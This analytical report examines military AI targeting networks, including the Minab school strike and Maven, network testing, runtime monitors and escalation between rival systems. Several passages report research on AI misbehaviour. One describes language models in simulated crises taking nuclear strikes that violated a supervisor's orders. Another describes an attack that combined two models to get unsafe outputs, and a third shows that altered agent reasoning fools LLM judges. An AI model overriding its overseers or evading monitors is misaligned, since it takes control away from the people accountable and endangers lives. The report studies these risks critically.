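*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises a CNN report whose sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old records, and that commanders set the alerts aside to move quickly. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left many fixed sites for later. That order makes sense for hitting the intended target, since a missile launcher moves and a building doesn't, but it can miss a change in how a building is used, such as its conversion into a school.

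Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two sources blamed "expediency" and said the decision contributed directly to the strike. Other staff might have caught the error, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 percent, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these teams reviewed the school site. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and the officials couldn't say whether it would have revealed the error. Even at ten minutes a target, one person working eight hours a day would need three weeks to review 1,000 targets, and ten people would need about two days.

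Many people were still involved. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews traditionally take part in a strike like this. But if they all relied on the same record, which listed the site as a naval base, their reviews were little better than a single review.

Ekelhof's account describes this process well, but here the people with different shares of control had different information. The analyst who had seen the changes couldn't stop the attack, and the commanders who could stop it didn't have her note or ignored the warnings they had. By Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's standard, the process failed to track the most important fact.

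#### What part AI played

Just Security reports that the preliminary inquiry into the Iran school strike attributed the error to outdated coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, and that officials thought an AI-assisted targeting system was an unlikely cause. Albergotti (2026) reached the same conclusion in March in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, based on interviews with former officials and people familiar with the campaign. The site was probably on a list that Centcom had built over decades, although early speculation had blamed AI for choosing it.

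Bloomberg's account, six months later, is consistent with this and helps explain why nobody caught the error. Planners entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials didn't know why the staff expected this. Palantir answered that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

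The alerts CNN described were in the target-development platform, and staff using Maven may never have seen them. That could explain why some staff were waiting for a warning if commanders had already received one. Seeing no warning on their screens, the staff could have assumed that somebody had checked the record, much as the crew of *Gettysburg* took silence from a faulty identification system as a sign of danger. The public accounts don't show whether this happened.

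On present evidence, both the original error and the decision to proceed with old data were human. AI probably sped up work on the list and gave some staff false reassurance, though only the unpublished inquiry could show how much either contributed. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) focuses on the use of outdated intelligence, which it treats as a failure to take all feasible precautions. A United Nations fact-finding mission also concluded in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

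Cohen's sources say Centcom has restricted access to what investigators learned in interviews, although officers still planning strikes could use it to avoid similar mistakes. A US official defended the decision not to order a separate intelligence review, saying the independent investigation was meant to replace it.

### How the tools could improve judgement

The Minab strike is also a good argument for AI tools. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since comparing satellite pictures or searching the internet might have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Software does not tire or get bored, so it can check the date of every record and compare every site with its older images. Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it.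 A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

Suppose that ten of the 1,000 sites on a target list have changed use since anyone last looked. Analysts would need about 167 hours to spend ten minutes on each site. If a program first compares old and new images and flags 50 sites, including eight of the ten, the analysts could use the same 167 hours to spend an hour on each flagged site and about seven minutes on each of the other 950, which include the two changed sites the program missed.

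Medicine offers some evidence that this division of work can succeed. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, AI sorted mammograms by risk so that radiologists could concentrate on the doubtful ones. They found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under the usual system of two readers, and did 44 percent less reading. However, hospitals eventually learn which patients had cancer, while armies often never learn whether a target was what they thought. Armies also face enemies who try to fool their sensors, a problem that mammogram screening does not have.

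In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average did worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better judges than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better judge. So a tool that searches for missing evidence and leaves the person to weigh it probably has a better chance of helping than one that gives them a conclusion to accept or reject.

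The benefit also depends on what commanders do with the time saved. Suppose ten approvers check 60 nominations an hour, spending seven minutes gathering records for each one and three minutes judging it. If software cuts the gathering to one minute, the commander could allow nine minutes of judgement for each decision. The commander could also keep judgement at three minutes and either reduce the approvers to four or have all ten check 150 nominations an hour. By the officials' account of Iran, the time Maven saved went into a faster and larger opening attack.

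## Predictability and testing of a changing network

When commanders use the time that software saves to attack more targets, they are relying on the network to work in battle as it did in testing. That is reasonable only if the tests covered similar situations and the network hasn't changed since.

### Consistent, anticipated and understood

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as how far one can say what an AI system will do. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes two kinds. Technical predictability is how consistently a system performs compared with its tests and earlier use. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate the system's individual actions in a given operation.

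A weapon can be technically predictable without being operationally predictable. Suppose a Harpy, a munition that searches for radars, attacks a matching radar 95 times out of 100 in one trial series after another. Its performance is very consistent, but a crew that doesn't know which radars the enemy will switch on still can't anticipate which one it will hit. Wallach (2016) points out in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* that engineers have traditionally judged weapons by their reliability. Reliability is close to technical predictability, so a good test record doesn't necessarily show that a weapon is operationally predictable.

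Understandability is how well a particular person can grasp why a system does what it does, and it is distinct from predictability. An approver who has watched the recommender for months may correctly expect it to rank low, fast tracks first without knowing why. An engineer may know every line of a program and still be unable to predict tonight's output, because that depends on tonight's inputs. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, note that neither predictability nor understandability is fixed or universally measurable, since both vary with the user and the surroundings.

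### Consistent machines in an inconsistent network

Suppose every machine in the example network always gives the same output for the same inputs. As in the earlier double-track case, one radar places a friendly aircraft 150 metres too far north and the other places it 150 metres too far south. This time, a thermal camera also reports the aircraft, in the correct position. The three reports reach the fusion model at almost the same time. The model adds a report to an existing track if the report lies within 250 metres of the track's average position. Otherwise, it starts a new track.

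If the camera's report arrives first or second, it moves the average towards the middle. The last radar report is then 225 metres from that average, so the fusion model records one aircraft. If the camera's report arrives last, the two radar reports are 300 metres apart and the model records two aircraft, which moves the friendly aircraft up the approvers' list.

Three reports can arrive in six orders, and the camera's report comes last in two of them. If all six are equally likely, the double track appears a third of the time. The order depends on link delays of a few milliseconds, which no machine's specification lists. The crew can't anticipate the result, even though every node is predictable and the engineers fully understand the merging rule. The designers could fix this fault by making the fusion model wait for all three reports, though this would add some delay.

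Networking can also make a system more predictable, because a crew can rely on a vote among independent sensors more than on any single sensor.

### Counting the combinations

If each of the ten machines has four operating modes, such as off, standby, manual and automatic, the network has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of modes, compared with four for a lone munition with the same number of modes. Testers running one live trial an hour, day and night, would need almost 120 years to try every combination once.

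Testers can do much better by concentrating on pairs of machines. Ten machines with four modes each form 45 pairs (10 × 9 / 2), and each pair has 16 combinations of modes, which makes 720 combinations to check. Each trial tests one combination for every pair, so about 30 well-chosen trials can cover all 720.

This method, combinatorial testing, is very efficient if two machines in particular modes are enough to cause a fault. But the Patriot battery's shootdown of an F/A-18 in 2003 required three conditions: a false track, launchers at "ready" and a system in automatic mode. Thirty trials cover at most 30 of the 64 ways to set any three machines. Testing combinations of modes also leaves out the weather, the distance to the target and the order in which messages arrive.

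### How many trials without a failure

Testers usually can't try everything, so they draw conclusions from a sample. If a network fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a run, testers can rule out, at 95 percent confidence, any p that would have made it less than 5 percent likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n when n is large, the same rule as for the flying hours over Iraq.

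To show that a network fails less than once in 10,000 times, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. At ten trials a day, that takes more than eight years. If the network fails once during testing, they need about 47,000 trials in total.

Live firings provide far smaller samples. In August 2020, soldiers testing IBCS, an Army network that links air-defence radars to Patriot launchers, shot down two targets in each of two flight tests. By the exact formula, four successes out of four are consistent with a failure rate as high as 53 percent. The Army also had evidence from simulations and ground tests, but the firings alone could show little more than that the network was able to work.

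Each update restarts the count of test trials. If each of the example network's three models changes every 90 days, a new version of the network appears about every 30 days. Ten trials a day would give each version about 300 trials. Even if none failed, that would show only that failures are rarer than about one in 100.

### Why repeated trials count for less in a network

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but trials of a network usually share a crew and the aircraft that play the enemy, and trials on the same day often share the same weather. Suppose a fault appears only in fog, and one day in ten is foggy. A five-day exercise then has a 59 percent chance of no fog (0.9⁵), in which case even 1,000 trials would not reveal the fault.

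The formula for the effective number of votes also gives a rough correction for correlated trials. Suppose testers run 100 trials a day for 30 days, and results from the same day have a correlation of 0.1. Each day's trials are worth 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.1), or about nine independent ones, and all 3,000 are worth about 275. If nothing fails, the testers can claim a failure rate below about 1.1 percent, rather than the 0.1 percent that 3,000 independent trials would support. They also can't estimate the correlation from their results, because they have no failures to compare.

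One trial can also affect the next. A crew learns the script, and software that keeps old tracks or notes may start the second trial in a different state from the first.

### Assumptions that agents weaken

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent study of this problem. Agentic systems are programs that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own sources and tools. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which such programs will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

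The researchers asked what rigorous testing could establish. They screened 26 public documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They identified the assumptions behind each practice about the system under test, then compared them with seven properties of agents, such as memory that lasts between sessions. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists. They arrived at eight assumptions in four groups and concluded that agents weaken all eight.

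The study excludes ordinary trained models like those in the example network, but several of its points apply to them as well:

| Group | What testers assume | How agents weaken it | The example network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can describe inputs, connections and acceptable behaviour in advance | Agents choose sources, tools and steps during the task | Mostly holds for connections and formats; harder for the full range of sensor inputs |
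| Stability | Trials are repeatable, results stay valid until a declared change, and the goal stays fixed | Small differences grow from step to step, memory changes behaviour, and priorities shift | Results may lapse with every model update |
| Composability | Results for the parts remain a guide to the whole | One agent's free text becomes another's input | Doubtful, because each model's inputs depend on the model before it |
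| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has the time and authority to stop it | Agents act fast, delegate work and change in use | Fails when nominations outrun the approvers |

One of the study's invented scenarios shows why stability matters. An agent maintains a naval task group's picture of the sea from one watch to the next. It gives the new officer its own inferences mixed with observations, and its stored memory affects what it does next. No rule requires a new test because nobody has changed the software, even though the system no longer behaves as it did when it was tested.

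Richard and colleagues locate the main weakness in the inference from test evidence to claims about the system in use. Even if the test results are accurate and the claim is clear, the fielded system may no longer resemble the tested one closely enough for the results to support the claim. Their account of where this reasoning can fail is persuasive, but they don't measure how often it does. They tested no military system and acknowledge that classified programmes may already have closed some of the gaps.

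The main proposal is to replace a broad claim, such as "this system is safe to field", with ten narrower ones. Three claims about specifiability are that the agent has a limited role, that testers can recognise a dangerous sequence of steps even when the final answer looks fine, and that software checks the most consequential actions against written rules. Three claims about stability are that operators can distinguish a real change from normal variation, trace its cause, and spread a correction in time. The other four require testers to assess the assembled system, examine the messages inside it, trace failures to their origin and look for emergent behaviour.

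The study makes no such claims for supervisability, because evidence about supervisors requires experiments with people. Where evidence is missing, it proposes that somebody take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty and that the approval expire under stated conditions. This is sensible administration, but it doesn't make the system safer while the approval lasts. Many of the technical methods behind the ten claims come from unreviewed papers, and nobody has validated them in military command.

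### Tested parts and an untested whole

Tests show how a part responds to the testers' inputs, but in the network it receives different inputs from the parts before it. In a 2024 experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker who combined two language models obtained unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time, although each model complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone. The attacker chose the combination on purpose, so the 43 percent figure is not an estimate for an ordinary network, but testing the two models separately would have missed the problem.

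Parts can also each be correct and still not fit together. In another of the study's scenarios, three agents plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance for the same campaign. Each plan is sound on its own, but each assumes the troops will be in a different place. In the past, officers from the three staffs would have found the conflict by talking to one another.

For the same reason, an improvement to one node can make another node worse. Suppose the fusion model has always rated helicopters 0.2 too high. During training, the recommender learned to subtract 0.2 from helicopter scores, and it forwards anything that still scores at least 0.5. An update then corrects the fusion model. A hostile helicopter that used to score 0.8 now correctly scores 0.6. The recommender reduces this to 0.4, so the track never reaches the approvers. The fusion model passes its tests with better results than before,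 and nobody retests the recommender because it hasn't changed. Engineers at Google summed up this problem as "changing anything changes everything" in 2015.

The motto is an exaggeration, because a change affects only the parts of the network that receive data from the changed part, directly or indirectly. An update to a radar casts doubt on earlier evidence about all three models and about the approvers' habits. An update to a launcher's motor may affect only the launcher, unless the assignment model uses the launcher's reports of its own condition. A map of which node uses which output would therefore show testers which tests to repeat. But such a map goes out of date quickly in a kill web, whose connections change from one attack to the next.

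### Testing at the Pentagon in 2025 and 2026

The largest public tests of NGC2 have been exercises. Division-scale trials in Colorado and the Mojave Desert revealed overheating and dropped connections that no laboratory test of a single program would have shown. But exercises also serve to train soldiers and help developers. The software and crews change during them, and each situation may occur only once, so they give poor estimates of how often faults occur.

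The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is supposed to provide independent judgement. It oversees realistic trials and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation of the office that cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Senator Warren's office (2026) puts the budget cut at almost 80 percent. Staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number of programmes DOT&E oversees fell from 251 to 152, according to Lebanon24, a news site relaying an article in *Responsible Statecraft*.

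Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year and promised better "lethality, readiness, and efficiency". GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, a review of the changes, found that they had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. This matters especially for networks, because the developer of one node has little reason to test the others.

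In September 2025, the office's last two directors before the cuts made a similar argument in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025). They noted that the Navy had updated combat software on ships during a deployment. They want to use AI alongside experienced human testers to generate test cases and expose hidden dependencies. They were defending their former office, but GAO's findings support their concern about lost expertise.

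Testing policy has also lagged behind the way developers now work. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* summarises a GAO report that compared Pentagon rules with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early and test repeatedly as a product develops. The rules for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but those for most major weapon programmes largely did not. A network that combines a new app with an old radar may therefore fall under both sets of rules. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five.

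Outsiders now have less chance to check the results. Lebanon24, citing the same article, reports that the Pentagon removed 25 years of DOT&E annual reports from public view. Officials said that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details and identify American weaknesses. That risk is plausible, but the reports were one of the few ways the public could learn that a system didn't work.

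### Contracts between components

One way to keep test results useful after an update is to write a contract for each node that states which conditions its outputs will meet if its inputs meet certain others. The fusion model's contract might specify a single track per aircraft, provided that every sensor is accurate to 150 metres. An engineer who tried to prove this would find that it also depends on the order of the reports, and could add a rule about timing before anyone fired a missile.

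No one can guarantee that a trained model will be right every time, so Richard and colleagues describe contracts that hold with at least a stated probability. If each of the three models meets its contract 99 percent of the time, all three meet theirs together at least 97 percent of the time. This is true even if their failures are correlated, because the chance that at least one fails can't exceed the sum of their individual chances of failing. If an updated model still meets its contract, and the contract covers everything the next node depends on, testers can still use their earlier evidence about that node.

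The second condition is the hard one to meet. A format check would accept a track that has a wrong identity given with high confidence, as long as the format was correct. Engineers can write a test for "accurate to 150 metres", but they have no reliable test for "similar enough to the training data". *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) notes that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee a modern model's behaviour, and contrasts this with conventional software. Nobody can test a large conventional program exhaustively either, but engineers can sometimes prove things about its written rules without trying every case.

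### Monitors during use

A monitor compares a network's behaviour in service with a baseline from testing. Suppose the recommender normally forwards 10 percent of tracks but forwards 15 percent after the weather changes. After about 320 tracks, the increase would be three standard deviations above the baseline, which is unlikely to be chance. At 200 tracks a night, the monitor would raise an alarm within about two nights.

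Rare errors take much longer to detect. If misidentifications of friendly aircraft rise from one in 10,000 tracks to one in 1,000, the first error would appear after five nights on average, and the monitor could count it only if somebody established what the aircraft was. A monitor that keeps updating its baseline may also treat a slow decline as normal. Richard and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and running some live inputs through it for comparison. This would show whether the current system had diverged from the copy, but not which was right.

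A monitor can also block an action, such as a launch whose predicted debris would fall on a hospital. This works well when someone can state the rule exactly, but "follow the commander's intent" is too vague for a program to enforce. Developers have tried using language models to judge agents' behaviour instead. In one benchmark that Richard and colleagues cite, no judge did well on every type of task. Another study found that changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, could raise the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 percent.

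Somebody also has to run the monitor after the developers leave. When GAO surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, as the Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But the office that promotes the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

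### Simulation, fewer configurations and staged release

A simulator that completes one raid a second can run 30,000 in little more than eight hours. It can also simulate a hundred aircraft attacking a town, which no live trial could do safely. But its results apply to the simulated world. Suppose 30,000 runs show a failure rate below one in 10,000, but one real situation in 100 differs from anything in the simulator. The network could fail in all of those situations, so no number of runs alone can show that its real failure rate is much below one in 100. Simulation therefore provides stronger evidence when it finds a failure than when it finds none.

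Restricting the network reduces what testers have to cover. If the example network's machines could each use only two modes instead of four, testers could try all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations in 43 days at one an hour. Makers of self-driving cars similarly specify the roads, weather and speeds for which a car is suitable. However, an enemy has an incentive to push a network outside its approved conditions. If jamming removes a sensor, the crew must either stop or continue in a configuration that nobody has tested. Restrictions also remove some of the flexibility that makes a kill web attractive.

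Staged release limits how many units a bad update can reach. The Army could give a new fusion model to one battery, wait ten nights, and then send it to the others. If the update misidentifies one track in 1,000, there is an 86 percent chance of at least one error among the first battery's 2,000 tracks over those nights, but the chance falls to 18 percent if it misidentifies one in 10,000. Ten quiet nights would also provide little evidence of how the model performs in a mass raid.

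Meanwhile, different batteries would be running different versions. If units can have either the old or the new version of each of the three models, there are eight combinations, and some may never have been tested. When an update fixes a dangerous fault, units that wait for it also keep operating with that fault. A force could send such a fix to everyone at once and keep the old version ready, but going back to it would bring back the fault.

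### Soldiers are unpredictable too

One argument against demanding perfect predictability from AI is that the same standard would rule out infantry. Commanders have never had fully predictable forces. Soldiers misread maps, panic, improvise and misunderstand orders, and nobody can inspect a brain to find out why. Armies manage this with training, exams, rules and supervision, and accept that much uncertainty remains.

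Models are easier to test than soldiers in some respects. Engineers can replay 10,000 recorded tracks through a model overnight, repeat the test after changing one detail, and restore the previous version if the new one is worse. Models don't get tired, and a test of one copy applies to every identical copy that receives the same inputs.

But identical copies also make the same mistake together. Suppose 100 batteries encounter an unusual type of friendly aircraft. If each human crew independently has a 1 percent chance of misidentifying it, one battery on average gets it wrong, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in a million. If all 100 use the same model, which has a 1 percent chance of misidentifying the type, the average is still one, but there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 get it wrong. Real crews share training and influence one another, as the two F-15 pilots did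 over Iraq, so their errors aren't fully independent, but they are still unlikely to match as closely as those of identical software.

Models also make different kinds of errors from soldiers. A commander can often guess what will confuse a soldier, because it would probably confuse the commander too. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a model's performance can drop sharply because of variations that a person would expect not to matter. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) contrasts the repeatable failures of mechanical systems with AI failures that depend on context. A soldier facing something strange may also ask for help, whereas a model does so only if its designers have built in a way to do it and the model detects that the input is unusual.

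*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that machines can't properly be said to decide or choose at all. That may matter for blame, but a commander who wants to know what will happen can ignore it and ask how often errors occur, in what circumstances, and how many occur at once. The paper's other point is more relevant to prediction. When an opaque recognition model only advises, a person still has to decide what to do, but the same model inside an autonomous weapon could cause attacks that nobody could have foreseen.

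Armies also replace soldiers gradually. A new lieutenant usually starts with limited responsibility, under people who have time to learn his weaknesses. An update to a shared model can change the behaviour of every battery at once, so a force needs much stronger evidence about that model than about any one lieutenant.

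## Escalation between opposing networks

A force can test its own network, however imperfectly, but in a war that network will also interact with an enemy's. Zachary Davis, in *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, warns that AI systems from opposing sides are likely to interact in ways nobody anticipates or can explain, which raises the risk of escalation. The argument behind this fear has four steps:

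- Each side's network reacts to what the other side's network does.
- Neither side can test the two together beforehand.
- The reactions come faster than people can review them.
- A local error can therefore grow into wider fighting.

Suppose the example network stands near a border, and the armies on both sides have radars that trace a missile or shell back to its launch point and guns that automatically fire on that spot. The fusion model misidentifies the neighbour's survey drone as an attacker, the approvers wrongly accept it as a target, and a launcher shoots it down. Without any further human decision, the neighbour's radar traces the missile and the neighbour's guns destroy the launcher, then the town's army traces the shells and fires on those guns.

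Commanders can prevent this particular exchange by leaving automatic fire switched off. The claim about testing is harder to dispute, because armies keep their thresholds and firing rules secret and can change them with an update soon after a spy steals them. Engineers can simulate an enemy's network from intelligence reports, but the simulation will be based partly on guesses.

### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation

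Escalation is deliberate when leaders choose to intensify or widen a fight and expect the other side to see it that way. It is inadvertent when someone acts on purpose without realising how serious the act will look to the enemy, for example by jamming a radar that also watches for nuclear missiles. It is accidental when nobody in authority intended the act, as when a machine fails, someone misidentifies a target, or a soldier fires without permission.

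One exchange can include all three kinds of escalation. In the border example, shooting down the survey drone is accidental escalation. The neighbour's artillery reply is inadvertent if the officers who switched on automatic fire thought of it as self-defence and didn't expect the town's army to see it as an attack. If the neighbour's government then orders strikes on airfields, the escalation is deliberate. Better identification might have prevented the accident, but it would not stop a government that wants a bigger war.

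### A simple reaction model

Suppose the town's army answers each move at 1.3 times its strength, and the neighbour answers at 0.9 times. Each full round then multiplies the intensity of the fighting by 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17, or by 1.17ⁿ after n rounds. The intensity doubles every ln 2 / ln 1.17 ≈ 4.4 rounds and reaches about 23 times its original level after 20 rounds. Those 20 rounds take nearly three weeks at one round a day, or ten minutes at 30 seconds a round.

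Fighting grows whenever the product of the two numbers is above 1. Here it grows even though the neighbour always responds with less than it receives. The neighbour's engineers could easily miss the danger if they tested their network against a copy of itself, because each round would multiply intensity by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and every exchange would die out.

The model leaves out a good deal:

- **Thresholds.** A network that ignores small moves can end an exchange early. Other thresholds make things worse, since a hit on the capital could bring a reply far stronger than 1.3.
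- **Ammunition.** If the opening shot was one missile and the town's army has 100, it runs out after about 18 rounds.
- **Human pauses.** Suppose officers step in at intervals and halve the next reply. If they do so every four rounds, the fighting dies down (1.17⁴ × 0.5 = 0.94). If they do so every five, it still grows (1.17⁵ × 0.5 = 1.10).

A harmless case from 2011 fits the model almost exactly. Two Amazon sellers used programs to price a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*. The Register (2011) reports that once a day one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other then raised its own to 1.270589 times the first's. Each round multiplied the prices by about 1.268, so they doubled about every three days. The higher price reached $23,698,655.93 before one of the sellers noticed, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011). The rise from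 $1 million to that price takes about 13 rounds, which gave people almost two weeks to notice. At one round a second, they would have had about 13 seconds.

### The stock-market flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, programs that reacted to one another helped cause a sudden crash in American share prices. A fund manager's program was selling E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade in fractions of a second, absorbed the sales for nine minutes and then sold heavily for three. Their selling increased the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Under the reaction model, such a loop sustains itself if each contract the program sells leads to about ten more being traded,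 because the program then sells 9 percent of those 11 contracts, or about one more.

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the exchange, CME, paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried none out (IFM 2011). Selling then eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51 (FOW, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*). The pause worked without stopping the program that had set off the selling, because it gave other traders time to react differently. An official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds could be too short if major news were driving the market (FOW, *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*).

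The crash supports the claim that programs can amplify one another's actions faster than people can step in. But the remedy depended on every E-Mini order passing through CME's computers, which let the exchange stop all buyers and sellers at once. In a war, no single computer handles both armies' firing orders, and neither government would let an outsider switch off its defences. The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but not within seconds. If only one army pauses for 30 seconds, an enemy aircraft approaching at 250 metres a second gets 7.5 kilometres closer.

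A market crash also tends to limit itself because low prices attract buyers, and war has no similar check. The exchanges later cancelled many of the most absurd trades, but nobody can undo a missile strike.

### Wargames with human players

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND ran a wargame in which players commanded forces that included autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve, much as a government might put troops on alert. If real commanders signaled resolve by giving their systems more autonomy, they would remove human review during a crisis, when a mistake matters most. Wong and colleagues also thought machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

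The study was exploratory. One wargame can show that a sequence of events is possible, but not how likely it is. Human players also escalate when no machines are involved. In the crisis simulations behind CSIS's *The Coming Storm*, most participants felt drawn to escalate though they expected to gain little from it.

### Language models in simulated crises

In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested 12 language models in simulated settings and found that the models sometimes took catastrophic actions without instruction, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders. According to a summary by Fujimoto and Benz in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

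*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the study closest to the reaction model. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead fictional nuclear powers against one another, and against copies of themselves, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to imitate a technical fault or an unauthorised act, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

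Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe, though already extreme, action, and the accident rule raised it to the maximum.

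GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so time pressure may not be the only cause of the difference. Even so, a model that was restrained in tests without a deadline can behave very differently when time is short.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested more models, but with single questions and no opponent. It posed 151 scenarios to eight models, varying the country and the wording and asking each version five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for one model to 23 percent for another. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, though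 the benchmark shuffled the options each time, which may explain some of the disagreement. If engineers can't rely on their own model to repeat an answer, they will struggle to predict what a rival's model will choose.

Not every game has shown AI to be more aggressive. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), an AI version of the US National Security Council handled a crisis over Taiwan more cautiously than a human one. China invaded when it faced the AI council and backed down when it faced the human one. Each council had only one outcome, so the difference could be chance, but restraint can also fail to prevent a war.

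### How far chat models represent weapon networks

These games are a poor guide to the border exchange. In them, a chat model is given a description of a crisis and picks an option as a national leader would. A weapon network instead turns radar returns into tracks and compares them with thresholds, and its fusion model has not been trained on books about nuclear strategy.

That last difference matters because chat models may escalate as a result of the text they were trained on. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) point out that the models learned from a literature full of threats and resolve, with much less about backing down or accepting defeat. States also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie conclude that such games provide data on language models, not on how people behave in crises.

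The results are more relevant to software that advises commanders, such as Maven's language functions or the Pentagon's planned Agent Network. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) had people and language models play the same US–China crisis, in which they set the rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon. According to Jensen and colleagues, the result shows that models can be more aggressive than national-security experts. If such a model's advice led a staff to answer each attack at 1.3 times its scale instead of 0.9, the exchange could grow instead of shrink, even with a person approving every step.

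### Three replies

Better sensing could reduce false alarms and so prevent some of the local errors that can start escalation. Davis accepts that better information would help stability if it led to better decisions. If an army made ten dangerous errors a year near a border, and one in 50 grew into wider fighting, such fighting would break out once every five years on average. Cutting the errors to one a year would reduce that to once every 50 years. This would be a large gain, but the remaining errors would grow as fast as before.

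Dispersal could reduce the pressure to strike first. If four launchers stand together, one salvo can destroy them all, so their commander has a reason to fire at the first sign of attack. If they stand at four separate sites, the same salvo destroys only one, and the commander can wait and check. Reactions would then not have to be faster than human review. This argument is weaker if all four launchers depend on one fusion model, because the enemy can still disable them all with a single attack on that model.

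These two replies also partly conflict. Sensors that distinguish a survey drone from an attacker may also find launchers an enemy has hidden. Davis warns that the ability to find and hit mobile missiles could make a disarming first strike look possible, and that even the perception of such an advantage can lead to miscalculation.

The remaining reply is that two networks may exchange fire, but the exchange does not become a larger conflict by itself because governments decide whether to widen a war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* offers some support. In randomised crisis games in early 2023, the extent of a rival's use of AI had no observable effect on players' strategy. But the games examined how people respond to uncertainty about a rival's AI, not how they respond after two networks have been firing at each other for ten minutes.

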